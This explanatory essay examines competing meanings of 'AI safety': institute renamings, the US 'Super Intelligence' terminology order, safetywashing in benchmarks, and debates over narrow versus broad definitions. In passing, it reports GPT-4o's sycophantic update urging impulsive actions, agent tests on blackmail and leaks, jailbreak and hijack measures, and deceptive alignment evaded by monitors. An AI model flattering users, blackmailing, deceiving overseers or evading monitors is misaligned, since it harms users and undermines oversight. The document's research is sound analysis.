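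| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 | Little sign of change |
| "Artificial intelligence" in US agency documents | "Super Intelligence" | September 2026 | None so far, because the definition is the same |

The initials can mislead too. The British institute is still "AISI", which was also the American institute's abbreviation until June 2025.

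### The UK institute: a narrower remit and similar tests

The British government launched the institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute promised to test frontier models before and after release, and to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI completely. Its remit therefore covered both frontier safety and some concerns from the trustworthy AI lists.

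Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 and said the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, to explain the decision. He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

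The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, objected to the removal of bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. The criticism was fair about the remit, since the 2023 announcement had named bias. Kyle's claim that the work would not change was more accurate about the tests. The AI Security Institute had done some early work on bias, but the results it published in May 2024 covered chemistry and biology, hacking, AI agents and jailbreaks.

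Kyle wrote that other parts of the department were addressing bias through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination and work on AI assurance. This work can't fully replace testing by the institute, which can often test a frontier model before anyone else outside the company. If a new model recommended too little pain relief for patients of one ethnic group, the institute would be well placed to notice before a hospital used it, but looking for that sort of fault has not been part of its focus since February 2025.

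In the letter, Kyle also widened the institute's work by setting up a criminal misuse team to study crime with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. Most frauds are far too small to count as catastrophes under California's law or in most developers' frameworks, so the institute now covers some harms that frontier safety usually leaves out. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country.

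Near the end of the letter, Kyle cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. A model can act outside human control without a malicious user, so a definition of security based on human intent would exclude this risk. Kyle counts it as a security risk because the consequences could threaten the country.

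The institute's later work fits this broader meaning. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research into keeping advanced AI under control, and in 2026 it published work on Mythos 5's attacks and on how hard AI systems are becoming to monitor. It also helped run a large study of whether chatbots can change people's political opinions, a subject close to the misinformation in its original remit. The institute has continued to work on loss of control and some social harms with "security" in its name.

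The exclusion matters more than the new name to someone checking a supplier's claim. A favourable result from the AI Security Institute may be useful evidence about weapons or hacking, but it does not show that a system treats patients fairly.

### The US institute: the same dangers and a new interest in competition

The American change went further. The US government set up its AI Safety Institute inside NIST after the Bletchley summit. In 2024 the institute described its purpose as advancing the science and practice of AI safety. It and its British counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

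In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre kept voluntary agreements with developers and continued to look at cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But it also had to compare American AI with that of rival countries, look for hidden access points and foreign influence in those countries' models, and oppose what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

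Its publications soon reflected the new mission. In September 2025 CAISI compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. Some of its measurements, such as how easily an attacker could hijack an agent, would have fit the old institute's work. It also measured how much the models cost to use and how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, neither of which is evidence of danger to life or loss of control. A headline that a model "did badly" in a CAISI evaluation could therefore mean that the model is dangerous, expensive to use or prone to repeating those narratives.

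The centre still works on frontier safety. On 24 November 2026 it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. Uplift is a common measure in tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), attributes the draft to "NIST CAISSI", apparently a new abbreviation for the same centre, so a search for "CAISI" could miss it.

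### The consortium and the international network

NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that had worked alongside the institute. NIST announced on 29 May 2026 that the group would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on AI measurement, innovation and adoption. The consortium's goals now include promoting the use of American AI.

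The consortium's six task groups have more to do with safety than its new name suggests:

- One group develops ways to check whether a system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. A hospital would want to know much the same about its dosing assistant.
- NIST restarted an earlier group on chemical and biological security, which is closer to frontier safety.
- Another group has "Bias Effects" in its title and also covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks. It aims to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.
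- The other three groups work on evaluation methods, on the risks and impacts of AI, and on standard templates for documenting data, models, systems and tests.

The UK government kept most of its institute's technical work but excluded bias. The American consortium's name no longer includes "safety", but one of its groups has "bias" in its name. The two governments therefore did not drop the same subjects, although the names could suggest that they did.

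It is much harder to judge whether the consortium's work changed. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The group grew from about 200 industry partners to about 280 members, but those figures don't show what the members did. The new goals are public but the earlier work mostly isn't, so there is no good basis for saying that the consortium abandoned safety research or that it carried on as before.

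Government institutes from several countries launched the international network in San Francisco in November 2024, and soon began running joint tests of models, including tests in different languages. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the joint testing better than the old one did. It also suits a group whose British and American members no longer had "safety" in their own names.

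### The US order to write "Super Intelligence"

Beyond the institutes' changes to what they call their own work, President Trump changed what federal agencies call the whole technology. Executive Order 14434, signed on 29 September 2026, directs them to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, quotes the order's statement that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms where the policy applies.

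As far as the law allows, the policy covers letters, public statements, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are unless amended later.

The order defines "Super Intelligence" using the definition of artificial intelligence in title 15, section 9401 of the U.S. Code, which has been law since January 2021. That definition covers a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. The system must also take in information about its surroundings, automatically turn that information into a model, and use the model to produce options. This is much broader than the ordinary meaning of superintelligence, which is something like Bostrom's idea of an intellect far beyond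 the best human minds.

That definition doesn't require the system to be clever. The hospital's dosing assistant qualifies because it uses a patient's details to recommend a dose. A program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments probably qualifies too. A printed table of approved doses and a pocket calculator don't qualify.

The definition may not last. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal must consider whether the new definition should replace the existing definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November 2026. By early December there was no public sign of a proposal, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately.

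If Congress adopted a narrower definition, "SI system" could mean something different in a later law than in a 2026 agency report. Anyone comparing figures across those years would need to check whether the number of systems had changed or only the definition.

### How federal documents now read

NIST began to change its website almost immediately. Wiley's alert quotes a notice that the agency was "working to update its communications". NIST's general page on AI dates from June 2017 but has been retitled, so citing it by its new title and original date would wrongly suggest that NIST had a programme on superintelligence in 2017.

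The new term also appears in accounts of events from before the order. In May 2026 more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on how to handle AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin sent in November, describes the resulting report as an examination of "super intelligence (SI) incidents". These include cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. A faulty dosing assistant could cause such an incident, but a reader of the bulletin could easily think the workshop was about machines more intelligent than people.

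Other agencies' pages invite the same mistake:

| Wording | How a reader might take it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| "USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence" | Rules for using superhuman machines | A notice about terminology from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
| The National Science Foundation as a major funder of "SI research" | Large public grants for building superhuman AI | Federal funding for AI research in general |
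| "SI-driven uplift" | Help from a superhuman machine | Help from an AI model, whatever its level of ability |
| "SI systems" in NIST's bulletin | Machines more intelligent than people | AI systems in general, including ordinary ones |

The notice in the first row, NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), shows the substitution clearly because it repeats the statute's definition but replaces one word with the bracketed "[Super]". It directs questions to the agency's Office of the Chief Super Intelligence Officer, a title that would alarm readers who know the term only from writing about human extinction. The National Science Foundation's web page doesn't mark the change this way, so readers have to know about it already.

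Many documents mix the two vocabularies. Giella found that a State Department page about securing the AI supply chain introduces the project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Half of the 12 Department of Energy projects announced as advancing "Super Intelligence for science" have "AI" in their names. The two terms usually refer to the same technology in these documents, though a reader might reasonably assume they refer to different ones.

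Spelling helps a little, because the order uses two capitalised words, while the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one. But NIST often uses two words without capitals, and journalists aren't consistent, so the author and date are better clues. If a US federal agency wrote "SI" after 29 September 2026, it probably meant AI in general, unless the document defines the term differently.

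Company documents need more careful reading. Hendrix reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, adopted Trump's term on an earnings call. Giella quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, using "superintelligence" in the older sense, in a warning about machines 1,000 times smarter than people. A reader who assumed both men meant the same thing could conclude that Meta was already selling the machines Wang warned about.

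Readers can also make the reverse mistake. On 23 September 2026, six days before the order, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on a plan by two members of Congress to prohibit one type of AI. A reader who applied the order's definition to that headline could think the plan would outlaw hospital software and weather forecasts. A later headline that the government was "investing in Super Intelligence" could then look like support for what the plan would ban.

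Representative Ted Lieu has promised that from 2027 members of Congress will use "SI" only for frontier language models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it. Lieu can't guarantee what other members will write, but if they adopt this usage, "SI" will have a narrower meaning in Congress than in federal agencies.

California has rejected the new name. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that keeps "artificial intelligence" as the state's term, whatever the federal government uses. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents this as "declaring the obvious". The state's frontier AI law and its agencies therefore still use the old term.

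Organisations that deal with both governments will need to know both terms. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey expects federal material to use "SI" while statutes, contracts, company policies and supplier questionnaires use "AI". For example, if a developer in San Francisco lost control of a model, the company might have to report an AI incident to California while consulting NIST's advice on "SI incidents" about the same event. Changing every reference could introduce mistakes, especially in a contract that relies on a statutory definition. It is safer to keep the wording of each legal document and add a note where the terms mean the same thing.

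## Errors that come from confusing the two meanings

Misplaced claims about AI safety often start with a test that a company actually ran or a framework it actually followed. Someone then applies the result to a danger that the work didn't address. This can be an honest mistake, because people in both fields call their results "safety".

### Evidence for the wrong kind of safety

A test result counts against a danger only if the result would probably have been worse had the danger been real. Let $E$ be the result and $D$ the danger. The strength of the evidence is then

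$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{no } D)}{P(E \mid D)}$$

A ratio of 20 is strong evidence that the danger is absent, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence at all.

The supplier of the hospital's dosing assistant might advertise it as "aligned with the NIST framework and therefore protected against catastrophic misuse". The supplier may have done everything NIST recommends for a dosing tool. But the results would have been just as good if the underlying model could help someone make a weapon, so the ratio is close to 1, as it is for a long record of correct doses. It might be slightly higher, since a supplier that documents its risks carefully may also choose its model carefully, but nobody should rely on that.

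OpenAI came close to the reverse error in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework, updated that month, included the statement "we build for safety at every step". On 25 April the company released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the framework's statement with OpenAI's later admission that it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy.

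A model could pass the framework's tests for weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement and still agree with a patient who wants to stop taking a medicine. The statement didn't present the tests as proof that ChatGPT was suitable for vulnerable people, so it only came close to this error. But "safety at every step" is easy to read that way, and OpenAI's own account of the episode lists mental health and emotional over-reliance among its safety concerns.

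Evidence that an AI system is fit for a clinic looks quite different. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a standard set of 1,100 test tasks drawn from cases in which primary care doctors consult specialists. Experts made 12,747 annotations on 4,249 options for managing patients' care. The study tested 20 general language models and four clinical AI tools, and following their advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

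That last figure matters because a weapons evaluation tests for the opposite fault, giving too much help. A model does well in such an evaluation by giving little help with pathogens, but it can seriously harm a patient by leaving out something the patient needs. So even an excellent result on the weapons test would not reveal most of the severe errors found in the clinical one.

The sign of this error is a conclusion about a danger missing from the test's description. A writer can correct it by putting the result and its limit in the same sentence, for example "below the developer's weapons threshold, but not tested on drug doses".

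### General capability mistaken for safety

More capable models tend to make fewer careless mistakes, so people can easily mistake greater capability for greater safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often safety benchmarks reward capability alone. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as advances in safety.

They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Using principal component analysis, they found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s standardised score on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is that benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is

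$$c_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\, w_j$$

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and compared that ranking with the ranking by capability. The correlation can range from −100%, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when the two are identical. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

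| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% |
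| TAP | Resisting automatically written jailbreaks | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed general capability. The bottom row shows that a more capable model is not necessarily safer, because the stronger models had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

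Sometimes the problem lies in the arithmetic of a score. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, which would be useful in a dosing assistant. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. If $c$ is the model's confidence and $p(c)$ is how often it is right at that confidence, the score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(c)-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p(c)\,(1-p(c))\big]$$

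Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. The second part shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a model's Brier score can improve even if its calibration doesn't. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first part alone.

Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind made this mistake. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has a set of ambiguous questions and a comparison set in which the passage supplies the answer. Scores on the comparison set had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety metric.

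A benchmark can correlate highly with general capability and still be relevant to safety. Accuracy on drug doses would probably rise with general capability, and fewer wrong doses would make a ward safer. Ren and colleagues were asking which research improves safety beyond what larger models would bring anyway. That question is useful to research funders, but a hospital needs to know how many errors remain, whatever reduced them. Capability is therefore a better guide to some parts of deployment safety than to frontier safety, where greater capability can also increase the danger.

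These results come from models that were current in 2024, but later work supports much of the argument. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together and the model has to say who is strong, when the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial model releases.

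Desai and colleagues also found exceptions. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests for excessive refusal, so general capability can't explain success on both. They also found that benchmarks scored by an AI judge resembled one another more than benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing did, so two "safety" scores may agree because they share a scoring method.

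Results for AI agents agree with the lower half of the table, but the evidence is weaker. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. General knowledge correlated at +0.60 with success at retail tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. In a larger group of 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, with wide uncertainty. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a popular measure of capability and a model's tendency to behave safely. These results suggest that capability doesn't by itself bring good behaviour, but they don't show that it causes bad behaviour.

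A model can also appear safe because it is incapable. The AgentHarm benchmark measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-worst result on a test of difficult science questions. The AgentHarm score alone can't show whether the model refused the harmful tasks or was too weak to finish them. If it was too weak, a more capable successor that was no more likely to refuse would be more dangerous.

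Another of their benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time. On R-Judge's main measure, which combines those two figures, it would score $2 \times 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69$. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

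There is therefore reason to doubt a company's claim that a new, larger model is safer because its scores have risen across the board. A fairer comparison uses models of similar capability, or the same model before and after safety work. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

### Engineering terms without engineering thresholds

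The term "safety case" suggests to a safety engineer that someone has set a limit and shown that a system meets it. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) warned that AI developers were borrowing such terms without the rigour behind them. This could give readers a false sense of safety.

Khlaaf first criticized "alignment", arguing that making an AI system follow human values is a system requirement, a statement of what the system should do. Safety also covers harm the system may cause while doing exactly that. For example, a driverless car might get its passenger to the airport as quickly as requested but endanger pedestrians on the way. Developers who treat a well-meant goal as a safety measure may never look for such hazards.

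The paper also objected to how AI developers borrowed methods. Engineers designed some hardware techniques for parts that fail at random and at measurable rates, but software usually fails because of its design. In cybersecurity, "red-teaming" tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. AI developers use the term for trying to get harmful answers out of a model, which engineers would call stress testing.

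As a remedy, Khlaaf proposed an "operational design domain", a term from driverless cars for the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a clear motorway may not be safe on city streets. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design under specific requirements, and have no certificate for vehicles in general. Khlaaf thought general-purpose models needed a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

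Khlaaf goes too far in saying that alignment isn't even a subset of safety. The paper defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings. If a model pursued a goal that involved disabling a hospital's network, its misalignment would be a hazard in that ordinary engineering sense. Alignment still isn't the same as safety, because a model with good goals can hurt people.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, extended the argument to defence and called the change in vocabulary "safety revisionism". Writing for the AI Now Institute, they compared frontier frameworks with engineers' four safety integrity levels:

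| Level | How often the protection may fail when needed | How much it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

On that scale, an infusion pump that stops 95% of the errors reaching it falls within level 1, the lowest level. Anthropic rates its barriers "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from known or occasional misalignment. If they worked 80% of the time, they would fall below level 1. The scale wasn't written for AI monitors, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that the rating lacks a figure for how often the barriers work.

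Khlaaf and Myers West give Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as an example of a borrowed term. The framework described setting a robustness target "based on a safety case". But in engineering, society first sets the target, and engineers then use the safety case to argue that the system meets it. A company that derives the target from its own safety case has taken over a decision that belongs to the public.

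They base that view on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Like William Lowrance, Starr left it to society to decide which risks are acceptable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people normally accept in daily life. Frontier frameworks give no comparable figure for the chance of a catastrophe.

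In defence, officials who approve equipment and know the term "safety case" from military standards may wrongly assume that an AI targeting system with a "safety case" has met those standards. Khlaaf and Myers West also fear that politicians will find safety easier to dismiss once the word suggests speculative disasters. They cite US Vice President JD Vance's complaint about "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech that also called for reliable power plants, which depend partly on safety engineering.

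Their main institutional example is Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for military use. The task force tested broad capabilities instead of building on established defence methods, and ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation. This shows that the military used the kind of evaluation they criticise. It is weaker evidence that frontier vocabulary led the military to use it, since pressure to adopt AI quickly could have had the same effect.

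Frontier safety researchers have a good answer to the complaint about context. A model that cannot design a pathogen cannot do so for any user or in any product. For a given kind of harm, a capability test can therefore set a limit that holds across every use:

$$P(\text{the model enables the harm}) \le P(\text{the model has the capability})$$

Anthropic makes an argument of this type when it says its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Researchers can add that the older methods offer no ready-made threshold. Khlaaf conceded in 2023 that tolerable risk is hard to determine for machine learning, because its failures are new and nobody can quantify them the way engineers quantify failures in control systems.

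But this answer weakens as models improve. Once a model has the dangerous capability, its developer depends on filters, monitors and restricted access. Safety then depends on how often those protections fail, which is what a safety integrity level specifies. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore have a stronger case with the most capable models of 2026 than they had with those of 2025.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the safety cases that frontier developers have proposed, but also uses established methods to sketch one for two frontier hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The sketch suggests that developers could keep the term "safety case" if they did the work it requires. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety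 Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and reached a compatible conclusion, recommending established risk management and measures based on probability.

A borrowed term is worth checking when it comes without a number, a defined setting or agreement on the limit from someone outside the company. The writer should supply what is missing or use plainer words. "We spent two weeks trying to get harmful answers from the model" is more informative than "we red-teamed the model", and it doesn't imply that the testing followed a standard when it didn't.

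### Two research communities treated as one, or as strangers

A ministry that wants advice on "AI safety" might invite only people who study loss of control and assume that their advice covers discrimination too. Another might decide that the two subjects are unrelated. Researchers who study the field also draw the line in different places. Ren and colleagues and Desai and colleagues count bias as a safety topic, while Roytburg and Miller count it as ethics, so combining their figures for "safety research" would add up different things.

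Roytburg and Miller wanted to measure how separate the two communities are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model removed irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. By this measure, 44.6% of the papers were pure safety, 45.9% pure ethics and 9.5% mixed.

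They then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper in the collection. In the resulting network of 4,564 people, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The share was 73.5% for links involving safety researchers and 68.2% for those involving ethics researchers. These figures are well above those from randomly shuffled labels, so the divide is unlikely to be due to chance.

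The 83.1% figure may overstate the divide between safety and ethics researchers, because 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record. The three percentages fit together if every link joins two people who each belong to one side. For every 100 links between safety researchers, there would be about 77 between ethics researchers and 36 across the divide, so 177 of the 213 links (83.1%) would be within one side. The calculation therefore seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to a side. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the communities.

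Other results also point to a modest divide. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of authors were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-author links. Of the pairs with one researcher from each community, 16.9% were connected, compared with 21.5% when the community labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected, so ethics researchers were slightly more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to each other.

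The paper also stresses how few people connect the communities. The best-connected 5% of authors sat on 88.1% of the shortest paths between communities. The figure was still 86.4% when the labels were shuffled, so nearly all of this dependence reflects co-author networks' reliance on a few prolific people. The abstract attributes the connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors.

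The 83.1% figure doesn't measure how separate frontier safety research is from deployment safety research. The study's safety keywords include robustness, interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and jailbreaking, so many of its "safety" papers may have nothing to do with catastrophe. Its ethics keywords include "AI in healthcare", so a paper on wrong drug doses could easily be counted as ethics. The study also excludes journals, preprints and company reports, and co-authorship can't show whether researchers read, cite or use one another's work.

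Choosing people by the problem is more useful than choosing them by their community. If the hospital's assistant recommended too little pain relief for one ethnic group, a fairness researcher would know how to measure the gap, and an interpretability researcher might then find what in the model causes it. Roytburg and Miller recommend this combination for auditing AI systems.

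## How broad a definition of AI safety to adopt

Anyone who drafts a law, a standard or a research programme on AI safety has to state what "safety" covers. A narrow definition covers only the harms that safety engineers have long dealt with. A catastrophic-risk definition covers only the largest risks, and a broad definition covers every harm from AI.

The breadth of the definition can decide whether a model counts as safe. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compared the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with California's SB 1047, a bill about mass casualties and huge financial losses that the governor later vetoed. A model could satisfy either text and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea that lets different groups work together although they understand it differently. This flexibility is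 useful at a summit, where governments want a declaration they can all sign, but less useful in a statute, because an inspector or a judge eventually has to apply the word to a particular system.

### Narrow: health, property and the environment

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) uses the familiar definition of safety from safety engineering as its baseline. That definition uses "health" mostly to mean physical health, but also covers severe psychological injury such as trauma. Safety engineers also study mental overload, for instance in a pilot reading a crowded cockpit display.

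The best argument for this definition is that people already know how to use it. Engineers broadly agree on what it means, and standards such as IEC 61508 rely on it. An inspector can ask a hospital how many patients received a wrong dose, whereas nobody has a comparable count for damage to democracy.

But AI can ruin people's lives without injuring them first. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes a Dutch childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars, and there were suicides. The narrow definition would count the suicides as harm but not the false accusations, which officials had a much better chance of preventing.

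A drafter who keeps the narrow definition also has to say where severe psychological harm begins. The EU AI Act bans some manipulative systems that cause psychological harm, but Fearnley and Habli point out that it does not explicitly define psychological harm.

### Catastrophic: only the largest risks

The main reason to define the largest risks separately is that, as Bostrom points out, nobody may be left to learn from the worst mistakes. Another reason is clarity. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky said that the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" needs a different name from the project of getting banks' AI to make fair loans. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, similarly advised people worried about deepfakes to talk about deepfakes.

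Krueger uses a separate name, "AI x-safety", for work on existential risk, which leaves "AI safety" free for everything else. The name is clear, but it covers less than frontier safety does. A cyberattack that killed 300 people could be a catastrophe under California law without threatening humanity's survival. A law about x-safety alone would not cover that attack, so the drafter would need another term for catastrophes that aren't existential.

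Tying AI safety to existential risk could also reduce support for safety work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, warn that it may put off researchers who work on safety for other reasons and turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general. Their warning is plausible, though they didn't test it.

### Broad: every harm from AI

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued for a broad definition of AI safety in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), written as Britain prepared for the Bletchley summit. They considered the prevailing technical research agenda inadequate and wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies the technology together with the people and institutions around it. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, they counted risks to human rights, social justice and democracy as safety risks.

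The Ada Lovelace Institute asked the British government for an "expansive" definition in the same year. According to Fearnley and Habli, the institute's categories included accidents, misuse, structural harms, such as misinformation that weakens democratic institutions, and "upstream" harms, such as poor working conditions further up the supply chain. At the time of the summit, the US vice president, Kamala Harris, similarly called for addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk" (quoted in Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*).

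Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the broad view its most careful defence. On their definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They accept that many researchers don't use the term this way in practice. Their question is which meaning it would be best to have, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

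1. A good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's central projects belong together, and it should help to reduce harm from AI.
2. The aim of reducing harm does explain this. It connects, for example, philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power with technical work on detecting unusual inputs.
3. A narrower definition would cut off projects that belong with the rest, and a wider one would let in projects that have no common aim.
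4. Researchers will reduce harm most effectively if they rank projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and if governments consult experts for what they know about preventing it.
5. Any other restriction, whether on the size of the harm or on the method, will sometimes push aside a better project or a better expert.
6. The broad definition is therefore the best one.

They defend the third step against the catastrophic definition by pointing to what researchers do. Most technical work uses existing models, and a method for reading a model's internal activity is useful against both small and large harms. Language models also produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text they learned from contained both. A definition that covers only catastrophes would separate these two problems even though they have the same cause.

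A catastrophic definition would also reward researchers for how they frame their work. Two teams could run nearly identical, equally good experiments on a current model, with only one team writing that the results will carry over to far more capable systems. Under this definition, only that team has done safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that the researchers who add such a sentence will mostly be those who already accept the catastrophic view.

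One worry is that a broad definition would disadvantage work on catastrophes. They answer that this work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect it would not, but give no estimate.

The fourth step is the weakest because it assumes that somebody can do the ranking. The two earlier guesses for expected deaths from a pandemic that AI helps to start were 10 and 1,000 a year. If one grant would cut that risk by 1% and another would prevent one death a year from wrong doses, the pandemic grant would save 0.1 lives a year on the lower guess and 10 on the higher. The ranking therefore depends on a number that nobody knows. A funder may do better to reserve some money for each subject, which is the kind of restriction the fifth step rejects.

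Their argument therefore shows what belongs in the field better than it shows how to run it. Even their definition leaves out questions that go beyond preventing harm, such as who may legitimately hold power over others, what explanation people deserve when software makes decisions about them, and what justice victims are due.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. They argue that defining the field by engineering methods would exclude its philosophical work and its proposals for governing AI, such as licensing models by the computing power used to train them. They add that traditional safety engineering has no counterpart to the harms an autonomous AI agent could cause.

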